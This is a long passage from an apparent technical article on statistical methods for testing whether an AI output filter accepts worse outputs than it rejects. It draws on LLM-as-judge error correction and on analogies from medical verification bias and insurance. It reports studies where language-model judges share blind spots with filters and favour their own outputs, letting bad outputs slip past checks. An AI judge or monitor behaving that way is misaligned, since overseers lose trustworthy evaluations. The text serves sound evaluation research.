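| 90% | 95% | 430 |
| 98% | 99% | 2,300 |
| 99.8% | 99.9% | 23,500 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many labels. The software package *evalci* (2026) calculates the number of labels needed, and can use a simulation instead of the formula when outcomes in the two groups are linked.

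The two groups don't have to be the same size. If a company already checks so many accepted outputs that it knows their quality almost exactly, only the rejected sample adds uncertainty. About 590 rejected labels are then enough to distinguish a quality of 75% among rejected outputs from 70% among accepted ones.

Very high or very low acceptance rates make one group scarce. If a filter rejects 1% of outputs, a random sample of 2,500 will contain about 25 rejected ones, and the margin of error on their quality will be around 18 percentage points. Sampling the two groups separately avoids this, but the pipeline must still produce 125,000 outputs to yield 1,250 rejections. If only 300 rejected outputs are available, labelling them and 300 accepted ones can reliably detect a difference of about 10.5 points when quality is around 70%. Labelling an unlimited number of accepted outputs would reduce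 that only to 7.4 points. If the 300 are all the rejections from a given period, labelling them gives the exact quality of rejected outputs for that period, so their sampling error matters only for conclusions about other periods.

### Outputs that share a prompt

The formula assumes that the labels are independent. Many pipelines draw several outputs for each prompt, and these tend to be good or bad together. If labellers check m outputs per prompt from the same group, and labels for the same prompt have correlation ρ, the required number of labels grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With eight outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 4.5, so 1,250 labels become about 5,600.

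Miller measured the effect on real tests of Anthropic's models. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one that treats questions as independent, so the test would need about nine times as many questions to reach the precision that the naive figure implied. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, the ratio was 1.88.

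The correct figure is the clustered standard error. The analyst calculates it by adding up the deviations from the average within each prompt before squaring them, so that deviations in the same direction accumulate. If a prompt has outputs in both groups, they belong in the same cluster. It is usually easier to avoid the problem by spreading the labels over more prompts.

Someone with a stolen card may try it ten times in a row, so Manapat recommends that a bypass release or block all the payments in a session together. For an AI agent, the equivalent unit might be the whole task instead of each action.

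### Sampling at different rates

If the tester samples at random within each group, p1 and p0 need no weights, even if the groups were sampled at very different rates. The base rate and the true- and false-positive rates do. In the worked example, each labelled acceptance stands for 60,000/400 = 150 outputs and each labelled rejection for 100. Without weights, the true-positive rate would appear to be 300/650 = 0.46. With them, it is

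(300 × 150) / (300 × 150 + 350 × 100) = 0.5625

Sampling at different rates within a group affects p0 itself. Manapat suggests releasing blocked payments more often when their scores are near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and hardly ever when the score indicates obvious fraud. A risk team can choose how the chance of release varies with the score to keep deliberate losses within a fixed monthly budget. Each released payment then has a weight of one divided by its chance of release.

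Leaving out those weights can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a filter rejects 1,000 outputs with scores near the threshold and 9,000 with much lower scores. The tester labels 30% of the first group and finds 240 of 300 good, then labels 1% of the second and finds 36 of 90 good. Pooling the labels without weights puts the share of good outputs among those rejected at 276/390, or 71%. The weighted estimate is (240/0.3 + 36/0.01)/10,000, or 44%. If 65% of accepted outputs are good, the unweighted estimate wrongly suggests that the filter accepts worse outputs than it rejects.

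In this example, each label from the low scores moves the estimate by one percentage point. Manapat describes performance figures at Stripe that jumped whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left the 90-day window. A low sampling rate for the lowest-scoring outputs makes sense if they really are the worst, but the test is meant to check whether they are. A tester who suspects an adverse filter should therefore sample them at a reasonable rate, offline if necessary.

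Pipelines that redraw until the filter accepts an output need another correction, because each prompt ends with one accepted output, however many attempts it took. A test that draws once per prompt and looks at the acceptances will under-represent prompts on which the filter rejects most attempts. Ziegler and colleagues therefore generated 100 extra continuations per prompt to estimate its acceptance rate, and weighted the prompt by one over that rate. The estimated share of injuries among delivered outputs was 3.0 in 100,000, close to the unweighted 2.8. The rejection rate changed far more, from about 25% of randomly drawn texts to 50% to 60% of the attempts made while redrawing, because difficult prompts generate more attempts.

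### Repeating the test every week

A developer who runs the test weekly on fresh samples will eventually get a false alarm. If accepted and rejected outputs are equally good, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. The chance of at least one false "adverse" verdict is 73%. If the developer instead adds each week's labels to the old ones and retests the total, the chance of at least one false significant result is lower, but still about one in three after 50 tests.

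One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of planned tests. With 52 tests, the interval becomes 3.30 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, and each test needs a little over twice as many labels for the same power. Another is to use a confidence sequence, a wider interval that stays valid however often someone checks it. A simpler approach is to treat a weekly "adverse" result as an alarm and confirm it on a fresh sample before acting. If there is no true difference between accepted and rejected outputs, the chance of a confirmed false verdict is then about 3% per year. The same problem arises when a developer tests many filters or many types of prompt at once, and *evalci* includes standard corrections for this.

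### Why "no significant difference" does not clear a filter

Suppose labellers check 100 outputs from each group and find that 70 of the accepted outputs and 73 of the rejected ones are good. The difference is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the accepted rate minus the rejected rate runs from −15.5 to +9.5 percentage points, so the accepted outputs could still be much worse than the rejected ones. If the true rates were 70% for accepted outputs and 75% for rejected ones, a test with samples this small would miss the difference about seven times in eight.

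To show that a filter's accepted outputs are not meaningfully worse than its rejected ones, the tester has to set the largest tolerable shortfall, called the margin, in advance and show that the true shortfall is smaller. This is called a non-inferiority test. With a margin of 5 points, the filter passes if the lower end of the 95% interval for p1 − p0 is above −5 points. The filter in the last paragraph fails because the lower end of its interval is −15.5 points.

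The margin should depend on how much harm a shortfall would do. The earlier identity p1 − π = (1 − α)(p1 − p0) shows how the filter affects what users receive. If the acceptance rate is 60% and accepted outputs are 5 points worse than rejected ones, users receive outputs 2 points worse than a random draw from all outputs.

If both groups have a true quality of 70%, a test with a 5-point margin needs about 1,320 labels per group for 80% power. For a good filter, with accepted quality of 70% and rejected quality of 60%, about 160 per group are enough because the true difference is 15 points from the margin. A useless filter can also pass this test, since the outputs it accepts are no worse than those it rejects. If the filter is supposed to justify its cost, the developer should require accepted outputs to be better by at least a set margin above zero.

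### Spending expensive labels adaptively

When expert labels are expensive, a cheap model can reduce the number needed for a given precision. In prediction-powered inference, the model predicts the quality of every output, experts label a random sample, and the analyst uses the model's average error on that sample to correct its average prediction. If the model predicts that 60% of rejected outputs are good, but its predictions on the labelled sample are 8 points too low on average, the corrected estimate is 68%. The sampling error depends on how much the model's errors vary, which may be much less than the labels do.

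Active methods also choose which outputs to label, usually favouring those about which the model is uncertain. Simply averaging the resulting labels would be biased, for the same reason that pooling near misses with low scores was. The estimate for each group is instead the average, over all its outputs, of

f + (L/q)(y − f)

Here f is the model's prediction, q is the chance that the output is chosen for labelling, L is 1 if it is chosen and 0 if not, and y is the expert's label. Dividing by q weights the errors found on labelled outputs so that they also represent the errors on unlabelled ones.

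Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, developed a version for comparing two groups, which could be accepted and rejected outputs. They used the odds ratio to compare how common an enlarged heart was in patients above and below 40, with labels for 10% to 20% of the chest X-rays. Their method was as precise as a plain random sample nearly three times as large. Planning the labels for each group separately is not optimal, because a label's value depends on how much it narrows the comparison. Other things being equal, their method gives each case in the smaller group a higher chance of being labelled.

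These gains depend on how well the cheap model's uncertainty scores predict its errors. Suppose the model gives a rejected output a 0.9 chance of being good and selects it for labelling with probability 0.05. If the output is selected and the expert finds it bad, it contributes 0.9 − 0.9/0.05 = −17.1 to an average that should lie between 0 and 1. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports that poor uncertainty scores can make active estimates very noisy and their intervals wide, and proposes a more cautious variant. Confident mistakes are a particular danger here because an adverse filter may also be making them, and a cheap model similar to the filter could make the same ones.

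*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses one item at a time to label from all those still unlabelled and can update the predictions after each label. Each item's chance of selection is always at least a fixed fraction of its chance under uniform sampling. Across eight datasets, the method was usually more efficient than an earlier one that had to label or skip items in a fixed order, but uniform sampling sometimes did better. A simple random sample is therefore a sensible default for a first test of a filter. A developer who repeats the test can use the early labels to judge whether an adaptive method would help.

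Other adaptive methods use resource-intensive checks to make better decisions about individual outputs. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) shows that the best policy sets two thresholds on a lightweight verifier's score and uses the resource-intensive check only for scores between them. Hajihashemi and Shen extend this to several lightweight verifiers. On four sets of reasoning and factual questions, their system kept wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections below a 20% target while using the resource-intensive check on 15% to 25% of answers. With one lightweight verifier at a time, wrongful acceptances exceeded the target on all four sets. The system also checks some confident decisions at random and records the probability of checking, so a tester can weight its labels accordingly and reuse them to estimate p1 and p0.

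Not every log of expensive checks can be used to estimate the quality of rejected outputs. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) uses a reward model to rank candidate answers and checks the highest-ranked ones until one passes. On problems with at least one correct candidate, this cost 2.9 times less than the best fixed policy in mathematics and 5.5 times less in programming. The method's guarantee assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct, which rules out an adverse filter. The method also leaves most low-scoring answers unchecked, so its records cannot supply an estimate of rejected quality.

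## Measuring quality without repeating the filter's mistakes

To compare accepted with rejected outputs, a tester needs quality labels for both. Experts are slow and expensive, so the labels often come from a judge, usually another language model, that passes or fails each output. Every judge makes mistakes. If those mistakes are unrelated to the filter's decisions, the test understates the quality gap between the two groups but still shows which group is better. If the judge tends to miss the same faults as the filter, a filter that accepts worse outputs than it rejects can look sound.

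### Errors unrelated to the filter's decision

A judge's sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. Suppose these are 0.9 and 0.8, for accepted and rejected outputs alike. In a group where a share q of outputs is good, the judge passes

m = 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.7q

The adverse filter in the earlier example had an accepted quality of 0.75 and a rejected quality of 0.875. Measured with this judge, those values would be 0.725 and 0.8125. The measured gap is −0.0875, which is 0.7 times the true gap of −0.125. The factor 0.7 is the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, known as Youden's index. As long as it is positive, the measured gap has the same sign as the true gap. The smaller gap is harder to detect, so the test needs about 360 labels per group instead of 150.

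Epidemiologists have long used the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978, to recover the true share from the measured one:

q = (m + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the accepted outputs, this gives (0.725 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.75. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the correction for language-model judges. When the judge's error rates are the same for both groups, the correction only divides the measured gap by 0.7, so it isn't needed just to find out whether a filter is adverse.

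To find the size of the gap, testers have to measure the judge's error rates on outputs with trusted labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a typical case, in which GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of items from scientific reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, its sensitivity was 0.871 and specificity 0.968. The researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, which assumes the rates were the same across all of them.

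The correction is useless if the judge never flags a defect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents that flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With no flags, the formula estimates the defect rate as zero or less, whatever error rates the analyst enters.

### Errors that follow the filter's decision

Now suppose that 60% of accepted outputs and 70% of rejected outputs are good, so the filter is adverse. The judge passes every good output. It also passes half of the bad accepted outputs, but only a tenth of the bad rejected ones. It reports

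accepted: 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.80

rejected: 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.73

Accepted outputs now appear better than rejected ones by 7 percentage points. With 1,000 outputs from each group, the 95% interval runs from about +3 to +11 points. More judge labels would narrow this interval without correcting the error in the estimate.

Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both groups makes the comparison worse. If the tester measures the rates on equal numbers of accepted and rejected outputs, the judge passes 23 of every 70 bad ones, a specificity of about 0.67. The corrected share of good outputs is then 70% for accepted outputs and 60% for rejected ones, when the true shares are 60% and 70%. The formula gives the right answers if each group has its own error rates.

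Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this kind when comparing two language models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a Youden's index of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed the bias towards Qwen but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, because the formula divides by Gemma's index, which is close to zero.

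A judge's errors are likely to depend on the filter's decision when the two have similar blind spots. The filter accepted a bad output because it missed the fault, and a similar judge will probably miss it too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. Let F be the share of bad outputs that the filter accepts, f the share that the judge passes, and ρ the correlation between these two errors across bad outputs. The share of bad outputs that get past both is

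Ff + ρ√[F(1 − F) f(1 − f)]

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. Dividing the total by F gives the judge's pass rate on bad accepted outputs.

If the filter in the example accepts half of all outputs, then F is 0.57, f is 0.33 and the correlation is 0.42. With F and f fixed, any correlation above about 0.21 would make this adverse filter look sound.

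### How far language models share errors

Correlations of that size are common. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false claims. After they adjusted for the models' tendency to answer yes, the average correlation between two models' errors on false claims was 0.25. They think errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing.

Earlier studies found that models often choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models and found that when two of them both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they agreed on the wrong answer about 60% of the time, against the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even after accounting for models having the same developer, so better models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models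 Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among people.

Adding judges therefore helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify pairs of sentences and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula for correlated samples, nine such judges are worth

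9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

Choosing a judge from a different company, a common precaution, may achieve little. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The judge's error rate matters at least as much. The bad outputs that both the filter and the judge accept are a subset of those the judge accepts, so a very accurate judge leaves little room for shared error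 even if it closely resembles the filter.

A tester can detect some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. A tester could run the same check on a filter and a judge when outputs have a clear opposite. The check would miss cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because neither model contradicts itself.

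### Judges that favour outputs like their own

Judges may also be lenient towards their own outputs. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), judges predicted whether programs would pass particular tests, which the researchers could check by running the programs. Eight of 12 judges wrongly passed their own failing programs significantly more often than those of unrelated models. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models, although it was the most accurate judge overall, at 97%. On a separate test of following instructions, a majority vote of five judges reduced the bias without removing it.

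Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found the same tendency in eight newer models. Each model answered 620 questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. Every model favoured its own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did.

Other researchers doubt that authorship is the main cause. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model's wrong answers come from questions it finds hard, and that it would judge anyone's answers to those questions unreliably. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much the judge's preference changed. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference was uncertainty about hard questions. Chae, Kim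 and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared in a blind test on a task designed to separate it from quality and style. Labelling a choice as the judge's own was enough to raise its score, whoever had made it.

When testing a filter, uncertainty about hard questions is no less a problem than self-preference, because a filter and a judge built on the same model will both be unreliable on questions that model can't answer. Favouritism matters most when a pipeline mixes several generators. If the filter and the judge both favour one company's models, the accepted group will contain more of that company's outputs, and the judge will overrate them. Hiding both the generator's name and the filter's decision from the judge may reduce the favouritism, but it won't make the judge reliable on questions the shared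 model can't answer.

### Correcting many judge labels with a few trusted ones

Prediction-powered inference, which the previous section used to save expert labels, also handles errors that depend on the filter's decision, provided that the tester applies it to accepted and rejected outputs separately. The estimate for each group is

ȳ + λ(j − j′)

where ȳ is the share of good outputs in a random sample with trusted labels, j is the judge's pass rate on the rest of the group, and j′ is its pass rate on the trusted sample. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. At λ = 0 the judge's labels have no effect, and at λ = 1 the formula subtracts the judge's average error from its pass rate.

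Suppose the judge labels 10,000 outputs from each group in the adverse example, and experts label another 300 from each. In a typical sample, the judge passes 240 of the 300 accepted outputs and the experts find 180 good, so the judge's pass rate is 20 points too high. Among the 300 rejected outputs, the judge passes 219 and the experts find 210 good, so its pass rate is 3 points too high. With λ = 1, the estimates are 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 for accepted outputs and 0.73 − 0.03 = 0.70 for rejected ones. The gap is −10 points, with a margin of error of 5.1 points. With expert labels alone, the tester would need about 680 per group for the same precision.

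Pooling the two expert samples would bring back the false gap of +7. The judge's average error over both samples is 11.5 points, and subtracting 11.5 from each group doesn't change the difference between them.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows that the method gives valid confidence intervals whatever model makes the predictions, provided the trusted labels are correct and come from a random sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. The best λ approaches zero as the judge gets worse, so a poor judge does little damage. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes versions that choose λ separately for each group and that work with small samples.

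The method works well in practice but can make errors. In Fiedler's biology case, it correctly found that Gemma led, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval excluded the true value. The savings are also limited. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

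The trusted sample must come from the pipeline's own outputs, for the same reason that planted errors are a poor test of a filter. In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, Weng and Huang (2026) tested models that check statements about videos. Some false statements denied that an event happened, while others kept the event and changed a detail, which is closer to the mistakes a generator usually makes. Choosing a verifier by its accuracy on denials lowered accuracy on changed details by 8.9 points.

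Human labelers can also make the same mistakes as the filter. A reward model learns from people's ratings, so if those people prefer confident answers to correct ones, the model will probably score confident answers higher. Labels from similar people will then hide the problem. Trusted labels should rest on evidence the filter did not learn from, such as the result of running the code, a check of the cited source or a specialist's judgment.

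### Combining several weak verifiers

With three or more verifiers, it is possible to estimate how accurate each one is from how often they agree. Suppose three verifiers make independent errors and are equally accurate on good and bad outputs. If each has accuracy a, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = a² + (1 − a)²

If every pair of verifiers agrees 68% of the time, their shared accuracy a must be 0.8 or 0.2. Assuming the verifiers are better than chance, it is 0.8. When three verifiers have different accuracies, their three pairwise agreement rates are enough to find all three accuracies. The filter could be one of the verifiers, in which case an estimated accuracy below 0.5 would mean it is adverse.

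*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that uses a more general version of this idea. Weaver turns the scores of many reward models and judges into yes/no votes, discards poor verifiers, and estimates the accuracy of the others from how often they agree with each other. It needs trusted labels for only about 1% of the questions, mainly to estimate the base rate. The answers it chose from repeated attempts by Llama 3.3 70B were right 87.7% of the time on average, close to the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini.

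Weaver is designed to choose good answers. Testing a filter with it is harder because the test depends more heavily on the verifiers making independent errors. Suppose three verifiers are each right only 60% of the time, with a correlation of one third between their errors. Any two of them will agree 68% of the time, the same rate as independent verifiers that are each right 80% of the time, so the calculation would rate them at 80%. If the filter shares errors with the other verifiers, their agreement will make it look more accurate too. In Kohli's study, two established ways of weighting judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even with access to the correct answers. Agreement between verifiers is therefore useful for picking outputs for experts to examine, but it is weak evidence that a filter is sound.

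### When only some outputs get the definitive check

Medical researchers know a related problem as verification bias. A definitive test such as a biopsy is invasive, so doctors mostly reserve it for patients whose first test was abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients:

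| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among those biopsied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases of disease (91% sensitivity) and was normal for 35 of 60 healthy people (58% specificity). But patients with normal scans rarely had a biopsy, so these figures leave out most of the cases the scan missed.

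The Begg–Greenes correction applies the rate of disease among biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result. Two thirds of the 100 abnormal scans gives about 67 cases, and one eighth of the 400 normal scans gives 50. Sensitivity is then 67/117, or 57%, and specificity is 91%. The scan misses many more cases and raises far fewer false alarms than it seemed to before the correction.

A safety filter has the same problem if staff review most blocked outputs and few accepted ones. With these numbers, anyone estimating from the review records would conclude that the filter lets through 9% of harmful outputs, when it actually lets through 43%. The weighting applied to the true-positive rate in the previous section is the same as the Begg–Greenes correction.

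Like most reject inference, the Begg–Greenes correction assumes that the unchecked cases in each group resemble the checked ones. Suppose 75% of a filter's accepted outputs are good, and 300 of its 1,000 rejected outputs are good. Staff review rejections only when a user appeals, and users appeal 30% of the good ones and 3% of the bad ones. Staff therefore see 90 good outputs and 21 bad ones, so 81% of rejected outputs appear to be good, and the filter seems to accept worse outputs than it rejects. The correction would not fix this, because it would apply the 81% to all 1,000 rejections.

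Small counts also make corrected estimates unstable. In the scan example, finding one diseased patient instead of two among the 40 biopsied after a normal scan would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. Estimates for a safety filter are similarly unstable when reviewers find only one or two harmful outputs among the accepted ones they check. Researchers can also overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 in which 26% had verification bias that their authors had not recognised.

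### Labels from later events

The quality of some outputs becomes clear later, such as when a team reverts a code change, a customer asks for a refund, or a cited court case turns out not to exist. Labels based on these events don't depend on a judge's opinion, so they are less likely to repeat the filter's mistakes. However, they arrive late and usually only for accepted outputs.

Filling the gap by using later events to judge accepted outputs and expert review to judge rejected ones would measure the two groups differently. In medicine, using different definitive tests for different patients is called differential verification. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the definitive X-ray test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of any sign of a clot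 during follow-up.

Counting accepted outputs as good unless a later event reveals a fault can hide an adverse filter when those events catch only some faults. Suppose 75% of accepted code changes are good and the team reverts a fifth of the bad ones within a month. Only 5% of accepted changes are reverted, so counting the rest as good puts their quality at 95%. If experts correctly find that 87.5% of rejected changes are good, accepted changes appear 7.5 points better than rejected ones, although they are actually worse.

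A fair comparison uses the same kind of label and the same waiting period for accepted and rejected changes, so some rejected changes, chosen at random, must bypass the filter. The developers who maintain the code shouldn't know which changes bypassed it, because they might watch those more closely and revert more of them. Even then, reverts will miss many faults and include some good changes that the team no longer wanted. If those errors are equally common in both groups, they shrink the measured difference in quality but don't change which group looks worse.

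## Comparing like with like: the correlation test from insurance

Accepted outputs may be worse than rejected ones because the filter picks the worse answers, or because it accepts more answers to difficult prompts, where answers are worse on average. Comparing the average quality of accepted and rejected outputs doesn't separate these explanations. Insurers' records have the same problem. Owners of new cars might buy more cover and also have fewer accidents, but the insurer knows each car's age and can set prices based on it. The positive correlation test avoids this problem by comparing customers only with others whom the insurer treats alike.

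### The test and its versions

The economists Chiappori and Salanié (2000) proposed the test in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*. If customers know something about their own risk that the insurer doesn't, the riskier ones should buy more cover and later make more claims. Moral hazard would have the same effect, since people with more cover have less reason to be careful. A positive correlation between cover and claims is therefore evidence of private information, moral hazard, or both.

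Chiappori (1999), in *Asymmetric Information in Automobile Insurance*, explains that the prediction holds only among customers who look identical to the insurer. An insurer may offer a group it considers risky a worse contract, with a higher price and a larger deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays). People can't choose their group, so a comparison across groups could show riskier people with less cover regardless of what they know privately. Finkelstein (2025), in *Asymmetric Information*, notes that many researchers therefore use one company's records and compare customers who were offered the same contracts at the same prices.

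Let c be 1 for customers with more cover and 0 for the others, and let r be 1 for those who make a claim. Among customers with the same recorded characteristics, suppose a share p has more cover and a share q makes a claim. The covariance of cover and claims is

P(c = 1 and r = 1) − pq

This equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the claim rates of customers with more cover and those with less. The test therefore compares two averages separately within each group.

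The difficulty is that a group of truly identical customers may contain only one person. Chiappori and Salanié used several versions of the test to deal with this. One starts from two equations:

c = 1 if Xβ + ε > 0

r = 1 if Xγ + μ > 0

X contains everything the insurer uses to set prices, β and γ are the weights the analyst estimates, and ε and μ stand for all other influences on cover and claims. The analyst can fit each equation separately as a probit model, which uses the normal curve to turn a weighted sum of characteristics into a probability. Each customer then has two residuals, the parts of their cover and claims that the characteristics don't explain, and the analyst tests whether the two are correlated. A bivariate probit fits both equations at once, assuming that ε and μ are jointly normal, and estimates their correlation, ρ.

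The version by cells needs no such assumptions. The analyst picks a few important yes/no characteristics, divides customers into cells by every combination of them, and tests in each cell whether cover and claims are independent. But the cells quickly become too small as characteristics are added. In the French data below, five characteristics would make 32 cells with about 200 drivers and 14 claims each, and ten would make 1,024 cells with about six drivers each.

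### French drivers

Chiappori and Salanié applied the test to young drivers in a 1989 survey of French car insurance. *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance with Deep Learning* (Maliar and Salanié, 2024) reanalyses data on 6,333 of these drivers, all of whom had held a licence for at most a year. Basic cover pays for damage to other people, and comprehensive cover also pays for damage that drivers do to their own cars. A claim here means at least one accident that was the driver's fault.

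| Cover | No claim | Claim | Total | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3,696 | 302 | 3,998 | 7.6% |
| Comprehensive | 2,203 | 132 | 2,335 | 5.7% |

Drivers with more cover claimed less often, by 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.7 to 3.1), and the correlation between cover and claims was −0.036. From this comparison alone, one would conclude that the insurers were attracting the safer drivers.

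But the two groups differed in ways the insurers could see. Drivers of older cars, for instance, were less likely to buy comprehensive cover. The two groups may also have held their policies for different lengths of time. Only about 40% of the drivers had cover for the whole year, and roughly 15% had it for less than two months. If comprehensive policies had lasted eight months on average and basic ones eleven, a gap of this size would have appeared even if both groups had claimed at the same monthly rate. Maliar and Salanié, like the original study, therefore weight each driver by the number of days insured.

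With about fifty control variables, Chiappori and Salanié found a correlation close to zero in every version of the test. But their models may have been too simple. The eight characteristics that insurers considered most important can combine in more than two million ways, and the probit allowed for few of those combinations. They also assumed the same correlation for everyone, which could hide a positive correlation among some drivers and a negative one among others.

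Maliar and Salanié replaced the probit with a small neural network. It uses a driver's characteristics to predict the probability of each of the four combinations of cover and claim. These probabilities give a separate correlation for every type of driver. The average correlation was −0.013 when the network predicted only for drivers it had not trained on. The average was −0.018 with random forests and −0.032 with boosted trees. No sizeable group of drivers showed a clear positive correlation.

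The result is less precise than some of the published intervals suggest. Maliar and Salanié report standard errors below 0.001 for many group averages, but these seem to reflect how much the network's predictions vary, not the uncertainty from having only 434 drivers with claims. For 6,333 people, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about ±0.025. In these data, a correlation of 0.025 would mean a difference of 1.3 percentage points in the claim rate, about a fifth of the average. Their second method, which checks the predictions against drivers held back from training, gives more believable intervals, such as −0.067 to +0.008 for the quarter of drivers with the lowest predicted correlations. The French data therefore rule out a strong link between cover and claims, but a modest one could have gone undetected.

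### Where insurers do find a correlation

Cohen and Siegelman (2009), in *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, reviewed the results across markets. They argue that the studies don't contradict each other, because there is no reason to expect the same result in every market.

| Market | Do people with more cover have higher risk? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | Usually | Members of a generous plan in Massachusetts had more major medical events than members of a cheaper one |
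| Annuities (income until death) | Yes | American and British men who chose to buy one died at about two-thirds the rate of men of the same age |
| Crop insurance | Mostly | Riskier farmers bought more generous cover for most products |
| Life insurance | Generally no | American and British buyers were less likely to die than the general population |
| Long-term care | No | Buyers were no more likely than others to need care |
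| Cars | Sometimes | The correlation varies with the country and with drivers' experience |

The value of both annuities and life insurance depends on how long the customer lives, so people who know they will die early should prefer life insurance, and people who know they will live long should prefer annuities. Surprisingly, researchers consistently find the expected pattern for annuities but rarely for life insurance.

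Results for car insurance also vary. In *Asymmetric information in insurance*, Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues found a positive correlation in another French dataset. Saito (2006) found only a very weak and insignificant one among Japanese drivers. In Israel, Cohen found no correlation among drivers with less than three years' experience. Among more experienced drivers who were new to the insurer, those who chose a low deductible made 36% more claims than those who chose the standard one. Drivers probably learn how safe they are only with experience, and Israeli insurers at the time couldn't check a new customer's record with other companies. Cohen and Siegelman therefore recommend testing subgroups separately. A filter might likewise select badly on only one kind of prompt.

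Cohen also had to make claims comparable. A customer with a low deductible can claim for small accidents that a customer with a high deductible must pay for, and so will claim more often even if both drive equally well, so she counted only losses large enough for either customer to claim. Developers have the same problem if they compare user complaints about accepted outputs with expert reviews of rejected ones.

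Customers may have private information even when the correlation is zero, because advantageous selection by cautious people can cancel out the effect of that information. De Meza and Webb (2017) object in *False diagnoses* that, under standard assumptions, everyone should buy full cover if insurers know as much as their customers, leaving no partial-cover customers to compare. The cost of processing claims could explain why some people still choose partial cover, but de Meza and Webb show that the existing tests then fail. Their argument depends on how customers choose between contracts, so it has no obvious counterpart for filters.

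### From policies to outputs

For a filter, acceptance again corresponds to cover and defects to claims, and features of the prompt replace the insurer's price categories. Within one type of prompt, the covariance between acceptance and defects is α(1 − α)(p0 − p1), where α, p0 and p1 are the values for that type. The covariance is positive when the accepted outputs are worse than the rejected ones.

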